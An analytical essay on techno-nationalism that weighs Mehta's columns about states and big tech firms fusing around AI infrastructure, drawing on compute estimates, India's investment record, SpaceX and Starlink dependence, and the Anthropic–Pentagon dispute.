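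Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated how much power each building could use by counting and measuring the cooling units visible in satellite images, since computers that use more power need more cooling. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, so Horinger has roughly 7 per cent of its capacity, or 13 per cent at the top of the range.

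Horinger is also less efficient than Colossus 2, with about two-fifths as much computing power per megawatt and per dollar. It uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in chips to American export controls. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. A government decision therefore explains a good part of the gap. Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI*, describes American officials and AI labs going further in November 2026, working together to stop China from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training models on the output of American models.

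The Chinese figures are uncertain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own data on Chinese systems as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is hard to observe. Chips also cross borders more easily than data centres do, and smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's computing power, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

The same evidence gives less support to another of Mehta's claims, that the main axis of competition is now how closely states and large firms can fuse. By his own account, China has fused them for decades, yet it is far behind in computing power. Access to the best chips has mattered more. The United States is not self-sufficient either, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

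### From dependence to authoritarianism

Mehta's most serious charge, which he bases on these three reasons, is that big capital "is happy to align with authoritarianism." He argues that advanced technology needs a capable state, that states seek dominance by aligning with big capital, and that big capital is content to help states gain social control.

Mehta argues for the earlier steps but only asserts the last. Expensive fixed assets make firms more dependent on the governments that control land, power and permits, and rivalry with China gives Washington reasons to favour its own companies. But he names no firm that has helped a government to control its citizens, and a company that depends on the state may obey because it has no alternative rather than because it is content.

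Firms' loss of exit could even help democracy, because an elected government can tax a firm, regulate it and open its records to the courts with less fear of the consequences if the firm can no longer threaten to leave. Mehta complained that capital mobility "constrained public power". He needs something like his January argument that the rich capture the state to explain why governments would use their new strength against citizens rather than for them. He does not use that argument in the February column, though it would make his charge much stronger.

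In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) also expect AI infrastructure to shape the balance of power, but they think democracies could pull ahead by building it. They and Mehta could both be right, since a democracy might gain an advantage over other countries while becoming less accountable to its own citizens.

Soon after the column appeared, Anthropic clashed with the US government, which did not fit the word "happy". The commentator T. K. Arun concluded in BasisPoint Insight in March 2026 that AI firms ultimately serve national interests. If Arun is right, the episode supports Mehta's point about dependence, but it hardly supports his point about willingness.

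Mehta offers two pieces of what he calls indirect evidence. The first is that nationalism in populist movements redistributes little and mostly serves as an "ideological veneer" for cooperation between political and business elites. But a believer in the familiar theory could accept this and reply that populists have simply let their voters down. The second is that the technology industry has given up its old libertarian hopes, such as currencies beyond the reach of the state, and has grown comfortable with control and surveillance. This change is real, but AI need not be the cause, since companies often view governments more favorably once governments become large customers.

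The control he worries about is control of citizens by states and firms. He does not discuss AI systems escaping human control.

He does not expect techno-nationalism to calm the backlash either. He argues that it does nothing about inequalities of power, and that if capital becomes more concentrated, the risks of financial instability do too. Later figures support this worry. By Fitzgerald's count, the four big spenders' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 per cent to about $62 billion over the year to September 2026.

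Mehta also concedes that his interpretation "certainly overstates the coherence of the transformation". Older institutions and markets will survive, labour still matters, and countries still depend on one another. Given this concession, his three reasons are more secure than his conclusion, because each can be true to some degree without the three amounting to a single alliance between capital and authoritarian government.

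### The choice for India and Europe

Mehta thinks the question for India and much of Europe is whether domestic capital and the state can combine on a large enough scale to compete, rather than the usual one of whether regulation should be light or heavy. Europe's prospects are modest on this measure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power by 2031.

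In an August 2025 column, he had already doubted that Indian capital could step up when the country needed it most. According to Vision IAS's *Can Indian capital step up when it is needed the most?* (2025), he argued that private investment had been stagnant for nearly a decade, even though the state had become more open to business. He attributed the weakness partly to Indian business's roots in trading rather than in building world-class firms, and he blamed financiers for failing to back companies that could compete globally. Pai's *Greater rivalry and social trust can make Indian capital deliver* (2025) quotes him as finding in Indian capital "little appetite for risk, no courage, little ambition for leadership".

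The figures mostly support him. According to The Star's *Why Indian companies are not interested in investing in India* (2026), capital expenditure was over 40 per cent of India's GDP in the boom years more than a decade ago and has since averaged about 10 percentage points less, even with more public money. Private firms spend 0.3 per cent of GDP on research and development, which Pai puts at a fifth of the world average. But Pai offers a more ordinary explanation than a lack of courage. Import tariffs and limits on foreign investment protect Indian firms from competition, so they can earn good returns by selling the same things to a growing home market.

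Mehta also thought Indian firms often invested abroad as a hedge against trouble at home. Kantha (2025), in *India’s Outbound Investment Surge Signals Confidence, Not Flight*, sees this investment as a way to reach foreign markets, technology and supply chains. Both motives are plausible, and the total amount of money leaving the country cannot show how much is due to each.

India's plans for AI are large by its own standards but small compared with those of American firms. The government wants $200 billion of investment in AI infrastructure over two years, and its national computing cluster has passed 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, on the way to 58,000, according to Puri's article as Kashmir Images (2026) printed it. Even if all 38,000 matched an H100, the cluster would have about 3 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. The four American firms will spend more than three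 times India's two-year target in 2026 alone.

Foreign companies could fill part of the gap, and the tax holiday is meant to attract them. That would put data centres in India, but it would not combine domestic capital with the state in the way Mehta has in mind. Financial investors can still leave India whenever they like. Foreigners have taken $37 billion out of its stock market since January 2025, and Asialink's *India's external shock is an economic opportunity* links this to the market's lack of AI companies.

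Mehta does not say whether India should want to succeed at techno-nationalism, and his columns support conflicting answers. In August he faulted Indian capital for its timidity, but also warned that the dominance of a few conglomerates made the country more vulnerable to foreign pressure. Yet those conglomerates are the Indian firms most able to pay for a data centre costing tens of billions of dollars. If the government helped them build one, it would strengthen the same kind of firms that he feared in January would capture it.

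## Rival accounts of who holds the power

Mehta's February column describes an alliance between states and big technology firms but doesn't settle which partner is in charge. Some writers think the firms hold more power because governments can no longer do their work without them, while others think the firms are finding out that a president can ignore or punish his own donors. The Indian foreign-policy analyst C. Raja Mohan is more interested in how India should deal with both. Most of these writers published before Mehta's column on AI, and none presents the argument as a reply to him.

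### Governments as customers

In *Muskism*, the historian Quinn Slobodian and the writer Ben Tarnoff treat Musk as earlier critics treated Henry Ford, as the face of a whole economic system. In an interview published six days after Mehta's column, Verfassungsblog's *Muskism Proposes Something More Like Social War* (2026), they reject the common description of Musk as a libertarian who wants a weak state. His rocket company, SpaceX, sells to governments and does best when they are ambitious. It wants governments strong enough to assert their sovereignty, as long as they do so by relying more on SpaceX. Slobodian and Tarnoff call this "sovereignty as a service".

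For instance, a government that wants better communications for its army can subscribe to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, instead of spending years launching its own satellites. The army gains an ability it lacked, but keeps it only as long as SpaceX provides the service. The government would struggle to find a substitute, since SpaceX carried out 95 per cent of American orbital launches in 2025 and more than half of the world's.

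The government can become dependent on Musk without corruption. In the podcast *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism* (Bateman, Tarnoff and Slobodian, 2026), Tarnoff credits SpaceX with cutting the cost of reaching orbit by more than 90 per cent over two decades. An honest official who picks the cheapest rocket therefore adds to that dependence. Mehta's January argument, in which the rich bend the rules, would not explain dependence that arises when everyone follows them.

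Slobodian and Tarnoff also differ from Mehta on territory. Mehta argues that data centres tie their owners to a particular state, while Slobodian and Tarnoff follow the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who separates legal authority over a place from the practical ability to get things done there. A defence ministry can have full legal authority over its own territory and still need a contractor's cooperation to fight there.

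However, their best evidence comes from one man's unusual hold on one industry. Governments that rent cloud computing have more choice, but not much. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a forum of short academic essays, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold 63 per cent of the world market.

### Founders who keep the votes

In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, a 2025 law review article, the legal scholar Cohen argues that governments find technology firms much harder to discipline than other large companies because they are often dealing with a person. She follows the political scientist Jeffrey Winters in defining oligarchs as people who use their resources politically, with economic effects, whereas capitalists use theirs economically, with political effects. In a democracy, oligarchs usually rely on the state to protect their property and concentrate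 on avoiding tax, but Cohen thinks the technology founders have gone well beyond that.

One reason is how they structure their companies. Many firms issue two classes of shares and give the founder's class extra votes. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and each of those 10 carries ten votes, the founder has 100 votes against 90 for everyone else. Musk owned about 42 per cent of SpaceX in early 2026 but controlled about 79 per cent of the votes. Growing companies traditionally accepted more outside oversight in return for outside money, but Cohen argues that these founders never had to. Fines also change little, because the company pays them.

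The other reason is that governments rely on these companies for infrastructure, including surveillance tools and mundane services such as data storage. Officials therefore have grounds to bargain quietly and go easy on enforcement. Cohen concludes that ordinary regulation will probably not be enough and that someone will have to invent new remedies.

She writes that the founders still depend on the state to enrich themselves, and so need it to stay strong and wealthy while they rebuild its institutions to suit themselves. That is close to Mehta's view. But her emphasis on founders only partly fits his list of leading firms, because hired executives run Apple and Microsoft, and Apple's founders gave up majority ownership before it went public. If those two companies treat governments much as Meta and SpaceX do, founder control cannot be the main explanation.

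### The gilded cage

Jerry Davis, a sociologist at the University of Michigan's business school, argues in IMD's *Welcome to the Gilded Cage* (2025) that the state holds the power. He starts by noting that technology leaders had paid millions of dollars and sat in the front row at Trump's inauguration, yet five months later federal antitrust cases still threatened to break up some of their companies.

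Davis considers several ways in which business might get what it wants. Donors may give politicians orders. Or, as the sociologist Fred Block argued in 1977, politicians may do what business wants without being told, because their survival depends on economic growth, which depends on business confidence. They can see quickly from financial markets when that confidence is slipping. In 2025 Trump reversed sweeping new tariffs after bond prices fell, and his adviser Kevin Hassett said the bond market had been telling them it was time to move. This complicates Mehta's claim about "the declining relevance of exit as a source of discipline", because bondholders can sell in seconds even if the owner of a data centre may be stuck.

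Davis's more worrying comparison is with Russia, where oligarchs helped Vladimir Putin gain power and he later jailed or exiled those who defied him. On this view, technology owners who help weaken courts and regulators are removing their own protection.

Davis himself calls the evidence mixed. Regulators had dropped many cases against Musk's companies, and more than 40 other federal matters had become inactive. The main antitrust suits against Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta also began before Trump returned to office, so continuing them is weaker evidence that he turned on his friends than starting new ones would be.

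Trade policy offers better examples. Nvidia promised to build hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of AI infrastructure in the United States and seemed for a while to have talked Trump out of banning sales of its H20 chip to China. The ban came anyway, as an interviewee recalled in The Week's *A new world order* (2025). Apple tried to stay neutral between America and China by moving some production to India and Vietnam, and the administration scolded it for not moving production to the United States. Taggart and Schindler, who give the Apple example in the forum by Atal and colleagues, describe a "re-embedding" of global capital in national strategy. Mehta used the same word two months later, but they put more weight than he does on governments conscripting the firms.

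### Raja Mohan's advice to India

Raja Mohan's column of 6 August 2025 begins with the American satellite that India used in 1975, in a joint project with NASA, to broadcast lessons on farming, health and other subjects to 2,400 villages. Private companies such as SpaceX now lead American space technology, and the government steers them through defence contracts and technical standards. According to Vajiram & Ravi's *India's Technological Journey* (2025), a summary for exam candidates, the column argues that the 1990s dream of a borderless internet has given way to a new compact between state and capital. Trump is aligning Silicon Valley's elite with American geopolitical aims.

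Mehta wrote nearly the same thing six months later, but he focuses on what the compact does to citizens, while Mohan, according to the summary, focuses on what it does to India. Mohan expects that AI will threaten outsourcing jobs and that American visas for Indian engineers will become scarcer. He recommends more research spending, a bigger role for private companies and preparing the workforce. Vision IAS's *Trump’s techno-capitalism, tech broligarchy and India’s challenge* (2025), another digest of the column, reports much the same advice.

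This view has considerable merit. Indians cannot vote to remove Musk or Trump from power, and India will gain little by waiting for America's arrangements to become more democratic. The partnership on offer may also be getting worse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* predicts that Washington will treat India more as a market for technology than as a partner in setting its rules.

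But the summaries of Mohan's column describe no safeguard against the political capture that Mehta feared in January. *AI and World Order*, an unsigned essay in India's World, also recommends that India accept the forces shaping AI and find its own model, but it at least lists citizens' rights and "the temptations of an overbearing state" among the things to be balanced.

### Oligarchs in plain sight

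All these accounts leave ordinary citizens with little to do. Müller (2025), in *Oligarchs are more visible than ever. That also makes them more vulnerable*, is more hopeful. The very rich normally defend their wealth discreetly, and some even pay to stay off the Forbes list of billionaires. When oligarchs take public roles, voters can see their conflicts of interest and check their promises. Müller thinks this exposure must be combined with "countervailing power", meaning trade unions, civic associations and democratic politics. He points out that Franklin Roosevelt had to build a mandate against concentrated wealth because the Great Depression did not automatically give him one.

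In early 2025 a protest movement called Tesla Takedown urged people to sell their Tesla cars and shares because of Musk's work at DOGE. Protests spread to 250 cities, and by early April Tesla's market value had fallen by nearly half from its December peak. Analysts at JPMorgan blamed Musk's government role for the fall in Tesla's sales and share price. Lockwood, who describes the protests in the forum by Atal and colleagues, still calls them "a weak weapon". DOGE's cuts had already done much of their damage, and the government classed vandalism of Teslas as domestic terrorism and brought federal charges against three people.

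Müller was right that visibility made Musk vulnerable, but protesters could also boycott Tesla because it sells cars to the public. They would lack that advantage against most of the firms Mehta worries about. Nobody can boycott a rocket launch or a cloud contract with a ministry, so most of the pressure there would have to come from Müller's unions and legislatures.

### Who depends on whom?

Events in June 2025 roughly tested Mehta's claim that advanced technology and the state now need each other. Days after Musk left DOGE, Trump threatened to cancel his companies' federal contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring Dragon, the capsule that took NASA's astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. Musk backed down first, which counts in favour of Davis's view. But Trump did not cut SpaceX off either, which is what Slobodian and Tarnoff would expect.

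*Starlink and Risks for India*, an April 2026 report from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes SpaceX and the US government as dependent on each other. SpaceX launches American spy and missile-warning satellites and is crucial to NASA. In turn, it needs government contracts, launch approvals, radio spectrum and orbital licences. The report notes that Musk's relationship with Trump survived their quarrel.

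Ukraine had much less to bargain with. Its army came to rely on Starlink soon after Russia's invasion in 2022. Slobodian says Musk turned the service off for Ukrainian forces late that year, crippling an offensive. The Takshashila Institution reports that he restricted access several times and refused a request to turn it on near Crimea. These may be separate incidents, and refusing to extend a service is less drastic than cutting it off. In both accounts, a private owner decided where an army at war could communicate. A senior Pentagon official later recalled that the department could not hold him in breach of contract.

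Mehta's account of exit leaves out the pressure a company can put on a country by ceasing to serve it, even if the company cannot move its data centre.

India has tried to protect itself through licensing. Under its May 2025 rules, satellite operators must send all Indian traffic through ground stations in India and may not pass it from one satellite to another. But according to the Takshashila Institution, inspectors on the ground cannot reliably tell what happened in orbit. India can revoke a licence afterwards, but it cannot make SpaceX turn the service on or off during a crisis. When officials in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands found smugglers using Starlink in 2024 and asked SpaceX to identify them, the company cited privacy law and referred the officials to American law enforcement or international channels. India does have some leverage because it controls access to its market. In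 January 2026 its space regulator rejected Starlink's next generation of satellites, which could connect directly to phones and avoid Indian ground stations altogether.

Who holds the power therefore depends on the country. Washington and SpaceX can hurt each other, while a small state may face pressure from both at once. According to Lockwood's essay, the American ambassador to the Gambia pressed its communications ministry in 2025 to license Starlink, using DOGE's aid cuts as a threat. For the Gambia, Mehta's picture of fused state and corporate power is accurate, whichever of the two dominates.

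It would become clear whether Washington or the firms are stronger only if one side carried out its threat. Suppose the government cancelled SpaceX's contracts. The state would clearly be stronger if it had its satellites flying on other rockets within a year or two, but SpaceX would be stronger if the government had to go back to Musk.

### Will control of AI stay concentrated?

Mehta's argument depends on AI remaining expensive, because that is why states have only a few firms to ally with. The best systems are expensive, as the big American firms' spending shows. But Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Some prices have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents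 a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent in under 18 months.

Chinese companies also release strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best are only months behind the leading American models. A hospital or a small government that can wait those months does not need a special relationship with Google.

Cheap AI weakens Mehta's explanation of the danger more than it reduces the danger. A police force could run an open model on its own computers. There would then be no bargain between capital and the state, but citizens would be no freer.

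Cheap models are also of little use to anyone who needs the best one. In cyber defence or weapons design, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and the leaders may use their best models to build the next ones. Even open models need computers to run on, and the share of AI computing power held by its five largest owners has been rising.

Some historical evidence supports Mehta's critics. Drezner, another contributor to the forum by Atal and colleagues, points out that only one of the ten largest companies by market value in 2000 was still on the list in 2025, whereas the ten largest economies were the same. Today's giants may well fall too, but if other giants replace them, power will still be concentrated.

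Measuring how many months open models lag behind the large firms' models, and how much important work governments and companies trust open models with, could help decide between these accounts. If the lag stays short and ministries in middle-sized countries mostly use open models and their own machines, Mehta will have overestimated the large firms' power.

### Do AI firms welcome the alliance?

Mehta claims that big capital is "happy" to help states gain social control. Some companies do seem eager to work with the state. OpenAI, Palantir and SpaceX have sought work with the American military, and Slobodian says that government offices are building Musk's AI into their everyday systems. But a company can want government customers without wanting authoritarian rule, and SpaceX's Starlink has sometimes worked against such rule. Musk activated the service over Iran during the 2022 protests.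 By early 2026 an estimated 50,000 smuggled terminals were in the country, and protesters used them to get round an internet shutdown. Iran is an adversary of the United States, however, so this is weak evidence of what SpaceX would do if Washington wanted a shutdown.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is a better test, because it set an American company against its own government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fought in court and in public over who would control the terms of the military's use of AI in war. In the podcast with his colleagues, Bateman remarks that the private company was the one defending civil-libertarian concerns. Tarnoff sees the government's actions as an attempt to "discipline capital", since the ability to wage war increasingly depends on a few firms.

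Anthropic was clearly unhappy, but its resistance did little for democratic accountability, because citizens did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. If the main limit on military AI is the moral objections of a company's leaders, the public has to hope that the next company's leaders will have similar objections.

In November 2026 Amodei proposed binding law instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also wanted laboratories to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

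Mehta's January column would encourage Sacks's suspicion, since a large laboratory can afford testers and lawyers more easily than a small one. But the waiting period would set back the leading laboratories most, and Anthropic is one of them. The power to block training would also give the government more control over Anthropic, an odd thing for a company to ask for if it only wants protection from competitors.

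Amodei's plan would bring AI firms closer to the state, but through published rules that courts could review and voters could change. Mehta fears an alignment between firms and the state that works through favours and loyalty. Whether the plan avoided this would depend on how the rules were drafted, especially on how much discretion officials had to block one company's training run and approve another's.

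The firms' motives would be easier to judge if Congress took up such a bill. Anthropic could then support or fight the clauses that would burden it most. The Pentagon's other suppliers face a similar test whenever a rival refuses a contract on principle, since they can refuse the same terms or take the work.
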